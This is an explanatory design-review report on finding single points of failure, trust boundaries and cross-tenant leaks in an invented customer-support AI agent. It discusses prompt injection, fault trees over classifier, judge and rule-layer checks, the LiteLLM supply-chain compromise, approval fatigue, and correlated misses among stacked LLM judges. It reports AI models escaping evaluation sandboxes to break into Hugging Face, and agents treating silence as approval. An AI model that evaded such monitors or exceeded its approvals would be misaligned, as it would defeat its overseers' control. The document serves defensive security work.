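# Checking AI agent designs for single points of failure, open trust boundaries and leaks between tenants

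## What is being reviewed, and what do the basic terms mean?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, browse the web and answer customers. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives only a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Because an agent reads text from many places and then acts, a stranger's text can influence its actions. A design review examines how the parts of such a system connect and where its protections are. This review looks for three faults: a component whose failure alone defeats every defence, a route from an outsider's text to a trusted system that nobody has considered,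 and a shared store or tool that carries one customer's data to another.

This report uses one invented agent as its example throughout. A software company sells its product to 200 client firms and runs a single support agent for all of them. The agent reads incoming support tickets and web pages, searches a shared index of documents, and keeps long-term memory across tickets. It can also query the customer database, send email and issue refunds.

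### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot change anything outside itself on its own. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the model's tool calls, holds permissions and handles outputs. Since every action passes through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum regards it as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement.

Tools are the functions an agent calls to interact with outside systems. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. The support agent's document search and database query are retrieval tools, and its email and refund functions are execution tools. Retrieval tools also carry risk, because whatever they fetch goes into the model's input, typically with no explicit mark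 of how far to trust it, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes.

An agent's memory is the information it keeps. The same survey lists four forms: the active conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store that persists across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents. The software usually converts each passage into a list of numbers so that a search can find passages close in meaning to the query, even when the wording differs.

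Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that the agent may act. Where they are kept matters as well as what they allow. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of the company's hosted agent service in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could obtain them just by getting the model to read its own environment. The engineers considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but that would have meant guessing what a capable model could not do with them. Instead, they made the tokens inaccessible from the container. For custom tools, a proxy now fetches the credential from a vault and calls the external service.

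That container was a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can run code and edit files. A sandbox confines only what runs inside it. Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that the sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covers the command-line tool Codex provides, while tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

### One request from start to finish

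Bolin also describes the loop that joins these parts. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a final message for the user instead of another tool call.

Suppose a bookkeeper at one of the 200 firms writes that the software company charged her firm twice for September, $120 each time.

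1. The harness takes in the ticket and builds a prompt from the company's instructions, the list of tools, any relevant notes in memory and the text of the ticket.
2. The model requests a search of the document index for the refund rules. The harness runs the search and appends the passages it finds.
3. The model requests the firm's September invoices. The harness queries the customer database under its credential, and the rows join the prompt.
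4. The rows show two charges, so the model requests a refund of $120. The harness puts the proposed action through its checks and then pays.
5. The model requests an email to the bookkeeper, which goes through the checks as well before the harness sends it.
6. The model saves a note about the double charge to long-term memory and writes a closing message.

By the fifth step, the prompt contains text from the company, the bookkeeper, whoever wrote the indexed documents, whoever filled in the database fields, and the model itself. The ticket was still in the prompt when the model wrote the refund request, so any sentence in the ticket addressed to the model would have been there too. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the values in the tool call (here the amount, the recipient and the firm) are model output, and that anything in the prompt can influence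 them.

### Why the model cannot guard the line between instructions and data

Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes for the model to read and treat as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types it into the agent, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in a web page, document or tool output that the agent later reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in his CV so that a recruiter's CV-scoring system will approve him for interview.

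SQL injection, the older attack in that title, lets a visitor insert database commands through a web form. Developers can fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, which force the database engine to treat whatever the visitor enters as data. Language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates commands from data.

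Developers do label the text. In the prompt that Bolin describes, each item has a role, and the roles rank in the order system, developer, user, assistant. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated what happens to such labels inside a model. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. In three of the models, the classifier still gave a probability of 79 to 88% that this was user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Labels, separators and written warnings are still worth using, but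 according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they do not create a hard security boundary.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one space without enforced separation. This is a single preprint, and a review does not need to rely on its theorem. Even if perfect prevention is impossible, a model could still resist nearly every attack.

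Some models now come fairly close to that. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July 2026 figures for attackers with fifteen attempts, who succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios. These large improvements make an attacker's work much harder.

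These test results still do not give a reviewer a boundary. Zero successes in 129 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even on the generous assumption that real attacks resemble a random draw from the test. Attackers can also retry. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and fifteen attempts raised that to 20.0%. Someone who can file support tickets for free can try more than fifteen times. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the injection comes directly through chat and higher ones when it arrives through tools and external content, which is how the support agent gets much of its text. Baig and colleagues make the general point that passing any number of trials puts a bound on the failure rate but does not show that failure is impossible.

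The review therefore treats the model as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares it to a program running under an operating system, which checks what the program asks to do instead of assuming it is well behaved. On this view, a robust model reduces the load on the other defences, but the system has to stay secure even when the model does exactly what an attacker wants. David C estimates the damage on the same assumption, as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also states the assumption in its *Design principles* for agents: "The agent itself is not a trust boundary." Security engineers dispute how much a detector adds to controls outside the model, but that dispute does not affect this assumption.

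### Boundaries, layers and tenants

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The support agent has one where the model's refund request reaches the payment system. A check at that point is useful only if the less trusted side cannot disable or manipulate it. Many agents have few trust boundaries. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that many agents built in the style of OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, run the model, tool execution, memory management and file access in one trust domain.

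Attacker-controlled content is any text or file that someone outside the trusted group can write or influence, even many steps before it reaches the agent. It sits outside the trust boundary. The attacker does not need any contact with the agent. Kim and colleagues class an outsider who can only alter things the agent may later read as the most constrained kind of attacker, but a highly realistic one.

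Defence in depth means arranging several protections so that an attack must defeat more than one of them. The reason for it, according to Huang (2026) in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, is that any individual control will sometimes fail. A single point of failure is a component whose failure or compromise is enough on its own to cause the harm under review. A component may be a single point of failure for one harm and irrelevant to another, so a reviewer has to name the harm (a fraudulent refund, say, or a leaked customer list) before looking for the component.

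A tenant is one of several customer organisations served by the same system. The software company has 200 tenants. An entitlement is all the tenants and data that a user's credential lets the user reach, and scope is the part of that entitlement that applies to the current request. An account manager who looks after 30 client firms is entitled to reach 30 tenants, but when she opens a ticket from one firm, the scope is that firm alone. A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider induces to use its authority on his behalf, in this case to reach data that is inside the user's entitlement but outside the scope of the request.

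Most of these ideas are far older than language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that several people share, and three of them recur throughout the review:

- Least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires.
- Complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority.
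- Least common mechanism: designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on, because each shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them.

A fourth principle, separation of privilege, applies directly to single points of failure. If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, the designer has to show that the resulting trouble is accounted for or does not matter. A design review uses the principles in the same way.

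### The support agent's defences, and three questions about them

The software company has given its agent five defences.

| Defence | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Incoming tickets and web pages | Flags text that looks like an injected instruction |
| LLM judge | Each action the model proposes | A second language model approves or blocks the action |
| Rule layer | Each action the model proposes | Applies fixed patterns and policies, without using a model |
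| Human approval | Refunds above $200 | A member of staff accepts or refuses the refund |
| Outbound network proxy | Traffic leaving the agent for the internet | Lets through only connections that company policy allows |

The classifier scored the bookkeeper's ticket before the model read it. The judge and the rule layer then both examined the refund and the email. The $120 refund was too small to need a member of staff.

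On paper this is defence in depth. The review puts three questions to it:

1. Is there one component whose failure alone would defeat every defence against some serious harm?
2. Is there a path from attacker-controlled content to a system that acts or stores, for which the design records no decision to forbid, restrict or accept it?
3. Can the memory, the document index or a tool call carry one client firm's data to another?

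## Which single failure would defeat every defence?

Three of the support agent's five defences share a machine, although the company's documents show all five as separate boxes. The injection classifier, the LLM judge and the rule layer run inside one model gateway, a service that carries every call from the harness to the models and tools. If a check takes longer than two seconds, the gateway lets the call through so that customers do not have to wait. The gateway also holds the agent's only service credential, which the customer database and the mail service accept from any machine.

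### The removal test

To find a single point of failure, a reviewer names a harm and goes through the system's components one at a time. For each component, the reviewer assumes first that it has crashed, timed out or lost its connection, and then that an attacker controls it. In each case, the reviewer writes down the worst outcome and whatever would still prevent the harm. If nothing would, the component is a single point of failure.

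Assuming that a component has crashed reveals different faults from assuming that an attacker controls it. If the outbound proxy crashes, no traffic leaves and the customer records are safe, but an attacker who controls the proxy can send traffic anywhere.

Suppose the harm is that customer records or money reach a stranger. The test then gives these results for the support agent:

| Component | Unavailable | Under an attacker's control | What still prevents the harm |
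|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Calls go through unchecked | Attacker reads the database and sends email as the agent | For records, nothing; for refunds above $200, the approver |
| Shared service credential | Agent stops working | Attacker does the same without using the agent at all | For records, nothing |
| Policy file | Gateway starts with no rules and allows every action | Attacker loosens all three automated checks at once | For records, nothing; for refunds above $200, the approver |
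| Logging service | Agent carries on and nobody can reconstruct its actions | Attacker reads logged prompts and erases traces | For records in the logs, nothing |
| Package mirror | New builds stop | Attacker's code runs in every component built from the mirror | Nothing, unless each build verifies its packages |
| Person who approves | Refunds above $200 wait | Large fraudulent refunds go through | The automated checks |
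| Outbound proxy | No traffic leaves | Traffic can go to any address | The automated checks |

The first five rows are easy to forget because none of them is on the company's list of defences. The logging service stores whole prompts, so it contains a second copy of customers' invoices. The package mirror, an internal copy of public software packages, supplies code to the gateway, the harness and the proxy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models under cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandboxes through a shared package service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

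The policy file failure is simple to fix. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that an agent start with no permissions and that designers explicitly enable each action. Under that rule, a gateway that cannot find its policy file permits nothing.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The removal test checks one component at a time, so it does not show which combinations of failures cause the harm. Engineers in the nuclear and space industries use fault trees to find those combinations. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updated it.

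A fault tree starts from the harm, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. NASA advises working backwards in very small steps. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blocked tap or no water reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to a burst main in the street will miss the valves in between, even though the main may turn out to be the real cause.

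The tree ends in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller group within it would do so. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for reasoning about fault trees, defines these sets formally. It represents the system's state as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each basic event that has occurred, and uses a function Φ that equals 1 when the top event occurs. A state with Φ = 1 is a cut set. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020) note in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* that a reviewer can find the cut sets without failure rates. This suits agents, for which such rates are scarce.

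Take "customer records leave by email" as the top event. NASA asks for specific criteria, so the reviewer defines it as an email containing customer records that goes to an address belonging to no client firm. Records that reach the wrong client firm are a different harm with a tree of their own. Working backwards:

1. Either the agent sends the email, or an attacker sends it with the agent's authority.
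2. For the agent to send it, the model must request it and nothing must stop the request. The outbound proxy will not, since the agent has to email customers and company policy allows the connection to the mail service. Human approval covers only refunds. That leaves the three automated checks.
3. The checks fail to stop the request if all three miss the attack, if the gateway times out, or if someone has loosened the policy file.
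4. An attacker can send the email directly if he controls the gateway or has the service credential.

Let M stand for the model requesting the email. C, J and R stand for misses by the classifier, the judge and the rule layer, T for a timeout, P for a loosened policy file, G for control of the gateway and K for theft of the credential. Then:

harm = (M and ((C and J and R) or T or P)) or G or K

The review treats the model as untrusted, so it takes M as given. This leaves five minimal cut sets: {C, J, R}, {T}, {P}, {G} and {K}. Four of them have a single member. If the reviewer had kept M as an ordinary event, a timeout would have appeared in the tree as part of the pair {M, T} and might have been mistaken for defence in depth. The review should therefore record the assumption about the model beside the tree.

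A fourth check of the same type would turn {C, J, R} into a set of four and change nothing else. Suppose each existing check misses one attack in ten, independently of the others, so that all three miss one in 1,000. If the gateway times out on one call in 100, timeouts let through ten times as many attacks as the checks do. A fourth check would reduce the attacks missed by every check to one in 10,000, but timeouts would still let through one in 100.

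The method also has a dual, the minimal path set, which is a smallest group of basic events whose absence guarantees that the harm does not occur. For the support agent, the company has to prevent T, P, G and K, and ensure that at least one of the three checks catches the attack. This list is more useful to the engineers than a count of defences because it specifies what they have to prevent.

NASA warns that a fault tree calculation treats a single failure as a double one if that failure appears under two names. A design document might list "judge times out" and "rule layer times out" as separate events, although both are the gateway timing out. The tree also contains only the faults that the analyst considered realistic. NASA advises always including human errors that can disable two or more components, which here means including a careless edit to the policy file as well as a malicious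 one.

Common-cause failures, in which several parts fail together because of a shared weakness, are harder to see. In NASA's example, three redundant parts each fail with probability 1 in 1,000, so if the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three parts, the probability of losing all three rises 10,000-fold, to about 1 in 100,000. Shorthill and colleagues describe the usual answer as diversity, meaning a different technology or method for the same job, but they also cite evidence that independently written software does not necessarily fail independently. Similarly, the three checks' misses may be correlated even if each check runs on its own machine.

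### Spare routes, failing open and failing closed

The term "single point of failure" comes from reliability engineering, where the harm is usually that a service stops. In a security review, the harm is that an attacker gets through, and preventing that often calls for the opposite design from keeping a service running.

NASA draws two fault trees for a pipe with two components in line between a source and a receiver. In the first, the receiver gets no flow if either component blocks it or the source fails, so there are three single points of failure. In the second, unwanted flow reaches the receiver only if the source supplies it and both components pass it, so three failures must occur together. Checks placed one after another work the same way. Each additional check is another obstacle to hostile calls, but it can also fail and block legitimate ones.

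Spare routes have the reverse effect. Another of NASA's examples is a motor fed by two parallel fuel lines, each with two valves. If one valve sticks closed, the motor still gets fuel through the other line. But the second line adds another pair of valves that could fail, and if both valves on either line stick open, nobody can shut off the fuel. A standby gateway would create a similar problem for the support agent, because an attacker could use whichever gateway had the older policy file. An emergency connection straight from the harness to the tools would be worse, because it would skip the checks.

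A component fails open if it allows actions when a check is missing, broken or unsure, and fails closed if it blocks them. The support agent's gateway fails open. Making it fail closed would remove {T} from the tree, but would also cause an outage for all 200 client firms whenever the gateway is slow. An attacker who can slow it down, perhaps by filing many tickets, could then stop the service but could not use the slowdown to steal records. The company can limit the disruption by deciding separately for each action whether to block it when checks fail. Emails and refunds should wait in a queue until the checks recover, while the agent could keep searching public product documentation.

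Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, currently offers two examples of failing closed. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when a script starts Claude Code without setting a permission mode, Claude Code denies any tool call that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance through a rule or hook. In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, if the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the model and asks a person, or ends the process if there is nobody to ask.

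Human approval can fail open too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating agent safety tests, records failed runs in which the agent treated urgency, delay or silence as approval and went ahead with a high-impact decision. Microsoft's remedy is to define the triggers for human review in code and have the software that coordinates the agent enforce them, because a model that controls when review happens can be persuaded to skip it.

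### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives programs a single interface to many language models, and companies also run it as a gateway. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, on 24 March 2026. Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were available from 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later. The malicious code searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, then sent what it found to a domain unconnected with LiteLLM.

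The entry point was a security tool. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the theft to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran in the company's build pipeline. They name three design faults:

- All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so a compromised step could reach credentials meant for another.
- The credentials for publishing releases were long-lived secrets stored in that environment.
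- The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it picked up a compromised release.

A removal test on the scanner would have exposed the problem. If the scanner is unavailable, the worst outcome is an unscanned release, but an attacker who controls it could publish a malicious release under LiteLLM's name, and nothing in the pipeline would have prevented that.

The maintainers still qualify their account of the cause with "we believe", but Google's open-source security team also names the Trivy scan in a report included in OSV's public vulnerability record, *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026). FutureSearch, which first reported the compromise to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how the owner's account closed the public GitHub issue as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that attackers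 had very likely taken over the litellm author's accounts. If so, the releases and the place where users would look for a warning both depended on the same person.

Exposure depended largely on how a customer had installed the software. Customers who ran the official Docker image (a packaged copy of the gateway and everything it needs) were not affected, because the image pins its dependencies to fixed versions. During the window, anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or whose agent framework installed it automatically, could have received the malicious code. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

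If the support agent's gateway had run one of these versions, the attacker's code would have run in the same place as the three automated checks and the service credential. This is event G, and it requires no prompt injection. The outbound proxy could have blocked the connection to the attacker's domain if the gateway's own traffic went through it.

Dholakia and Jaff's repairs address the three faults. Unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing will each run in an isolated environment. Short-lived credentials will replace the stored ones, and signatures will let users verify that a release came from the company. The engineers are also pinning the pipeline's dependencies and adding a waiting period before they adopt new versions. Pinning and waiting also delay security fixes, so a company that adopts them needs an exception for urgent patches.

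### Is a person a reliable last barrier?

Before the support agent can issue a refund above $200, a member of staff must approve it as the last barrier. Text in a ticket could rewrite the LLM judge's instructions but not that person's. How much protection the approval adds depends on whether the person reads the request.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. These rates do not prove carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place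 of the real one.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

Human review added little to the automated check. People refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

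A vendor published these figures to support a change in its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and may have cared less about the consequences than an employee would. A finance clerk may also find a refund easier to judge than the testers found a shell command. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

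Some users remove the barrier themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules to approve shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the figure suggests they pay more attention to a substantial decision than to one of many small requests.

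For the removal test, a reviewer should assume that an approver who sees many similar requests will approve all of them. The company can make approval more reliable by sending fewer requests and by showing the amount, the payee and the original invoice from its own records instead of the agent's summary. Refunds below the $200 threshold never reach a person, and 50 refunds of $199 come to $9,950, so the payment system needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each refund.

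### Remedies for each kind of finding

| Finding | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One credential opens several systems | Split it, with a separate identity and narrow permissions for each agent and task | More credentials to issue, renew and revoke |
| Several checks share a process, a policy file or an administrator | Move one check to another process with a different owner | Slower calls, and two teams to coordinate |
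| A broken or slow check lets actions through | Fail closed | Outages, which an attacker may be able to cause |
| One action, or a run of small ones, can do unlimited damage | Cap the amount, the number of records and the total per day | Staff must handle legitimate large requests |
| All the checks could miss the same attack | Add a barrier of a different kind | Engineering work, and some lost flexibility |

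Splitting credentials also helps after an incident. Microsoft points out that if each agent has its own identity, a company can revoke one agent's access without disabling the others. AWS recommends limiting credentials further, to a single session.

A different kind of barrier should not depend on the same judgement or input as the existing ones. Claude Code's auto mode partly meets this requirement. One detector scans the files and web pages that the agent reads, while a separate classifier approves actions. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic excludes tool outputs and the agent's explanations so that text from either source cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. The classifier still missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be between about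 9% and 30%.

This arrangement would not work unchanged for the support agent. A coding agent works for its user, so the classifier can treat the user's messages as evidence of permission. A support ticket comes from an outsider, so a classifier that reads it to decide what the customer authorised may be relying on text written by an attacker.

A structural control avoids this problem because it uses the interface or credentials to make an action impossible, whatever the model decides. The company could move email into a separate mail service run by another team. That service would accept a ticket number and a message, look up the recipient in the contact records, and give the model no field for an address. It would hold the only credential for sending email. The gateway would fail closed and keep a credential that can read the database but cannot change the contact records.

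With these changes, a timeout delays the email instead of releasing it, and a thief needs two credentials instead of one. An attacker who controls the gateway or the policy file cannot email a stranger unless he also gets the stranger's address into the contact records, so {G} and {P} become pairs. He can still read the database through the gateway, so the reviewer needs a separate tree for records that leave over the network, where the outbound proxy is the main barrier. The changes also inconvenience customers such as the bookkeeper. If she writes from a new address, she gets no reply there until a member of staff updates her contact record.

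The new mail service is the one remaining single point of failure. An attacker who controlled it could read every outgoing email but nothing else, because the service has no access to the database. The company may reasonably accept that risk if the review records the decision and names the person who made it.

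## How much protection does each extra guardrail add?

The support agent's fault tree multiplies three separate miss rates of one in ten to estimate that the classifier, the judge and the rule layer would all miss one attack in 1,000. The multiplication argument for stacking guardrails is that the joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, equals the product of the separate miss rates. This assumes that the layers miss actions independently, so a harmful action that gets past the judge must be no more likely than any other to get past the rule layer.

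Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together with probability one in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai write about methods of training AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to checks on an agent's actions.

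### Measuring the overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested the assumption on checks much like the support agent's. Yang ran one rule layer and four LLM judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them labeled "block". Each check could block an action, allow it, allow it with a warning or send it to a person for review. The next table counts review as a catch.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses expected | Joint misses found | φ | Equivalent layers |
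|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 | 2.1 |

Multiplying the individual miss rates gave nearly the right combined miss rate for the rule layer and the judge. The two judges together missed almost five times as many actions as this method predicted, because about half of the actions that one judge missed also got past the other.

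The correlation φ in the table scores each check 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and p₁₂ is the joint miss rate, then:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Independent checks have a φ of 0, and checks that miss exactly the same actions have a φ of 1. A negative φ means the checks tend to miss different actions. φ cannot reach 1 when two checks have different miss rates, so Yang also compares it with the highest value the two rates allow.

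Reliability engineers more often use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its redundant partners. In NASA's example of three redundant parts, it was 1%. For the two judges, it is about 46%, assuming that every joint miss comes either from a common cause or from two separate misses coinciding by chance. The beta factor measures how strongly failures are linked, but not how many layers a stack is worth.

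Yang's own measure does. It is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate observed:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The formula uses logarithms because each independent layer multiplies the miss rate once more, and n counts the multiplications. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the two judges the company would pay for give as much protection as about 1.3 independent ones.

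When layers have different miss rates, n is above 1 even if they overlap completely. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the best layer's miss rate, so n has a floor of ln(lowest separate miss rate) / ln(geometric mean). If both checks miss 10%, the floor is 1. If one misses 50% and the other 5%, the floor is about 1.6, and a score of 1.6 would mean the weaker check added nothing. A reviewer therefore needs to see both n and its floor.

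### Rules and judges miss different actions

The rule layer in the study consists of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a program for checking agents' actions that Yang introduced in earlier reports. The four judges are Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the next table, which uses a stricter count than the first, any action that a check did not block outright is a miss.

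| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Any two judges together counted as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rule layer plus any one judge counted as 1.86 to 2.09. On the strict count, the rule layer and any one judge both missed 7 to 14 actions, while all four judges missed the same 19. The last row is based on only two joint misses, so its figure is a rough bound rather than an estimate.

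Using a second judge from another company helped little. Yang ran a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three collections of actions. Pairs made up of this judge and one of the others gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers on the strict count, about the same as a pair of Claude models. The OpenAI and DeepSeek pair scored 1.26.

A check's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much protection it would add. Yang counted the harmful actions that each of the four possible stacks of three judges let through but an additional check caught, then added up the four counts. On the strict count, the total was 86 for the rule layer and 22 for a fourth judge. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but its total stayed at 86 because the judges already caught the additional harmful actions that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed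 85.7% of harmful actions by itself but still caught nine that the judges had let through.

None of this establishes that rules and judges fail independently. Yang tested for independence using the odds ratio, which divides the odds that one check misses an action when the other also misses it by the odds when the other catches it. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang decided in advance to count a pair as independent if its ratio was reliably between 0.5 and 2. No pair met that standard, and for the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with any ratio from 0.31 to 10.02. Yang concludes that the study detected no overlap, which is weaker than finding that none exists.

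All three collections also came from the AgentTrust project. When Yang ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on risky shell commands collected by another team, every check missed most of the commands. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs that included the rule layer scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer still added more than a second judge did, but by a smaller margin than on Yang's own data.

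### Does sending an action to a person count as stopping it?

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. The other judges referred between 2 and 17, and the rule layer referred 3. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether these referrals were counted as catches or misses.

| What Yang measured | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
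| φ between GPT-5.5 and each other judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 catches that three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when GPT-5.5 joins one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons, out of 12 on one collection, in which a rule layer and judge clearly beat two judges | 6 | 12 |

GPT-5.5 appears to be the most accurate judge and the least similar to the others when referrals count as catches, but it is an ordinary judge that adds less protection when they count as misses. In every row, counting referrals as catches favours the check that refers most often, although a referral stops a request only if somebody reads and refuses it.

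Yang had no data on what people do with referrals. Anthropic's experiment gives some idea, since its 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. At that rate, people would have stopped about six of the 47. The support agent's small refunds never reach a person. When the company tests its checks, it should therefore record referrals separately and count one as a catch only if a staff member receives the request and has been shown to refuse bad ones.

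### Independence is not competence

One of Yang's collections covers cloud accounts, build systems and other areas that the default rules were not written for. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in that collection, or 52.9%. It missed about 6% in the other two, but both figures understate how often it misses harmful actions, because the developers had tuned the rules on one of those collections and added a rule to cover a gap that a case in the other exposed.

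Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful actions and the rule layer fails independently of it. A rule layer that misses 6% reduces the joint miss rate to 0.6%, but one that misses 53% reduces it only to 5.3%. The equivalent number of layers, n, is 2 in both cases because it measures the joint miss rate relative to the layers' average miss rate, however high that average is. A company that looked only at n could fail to notice that its rule layer stops less than half of the harmful actions that reach it.

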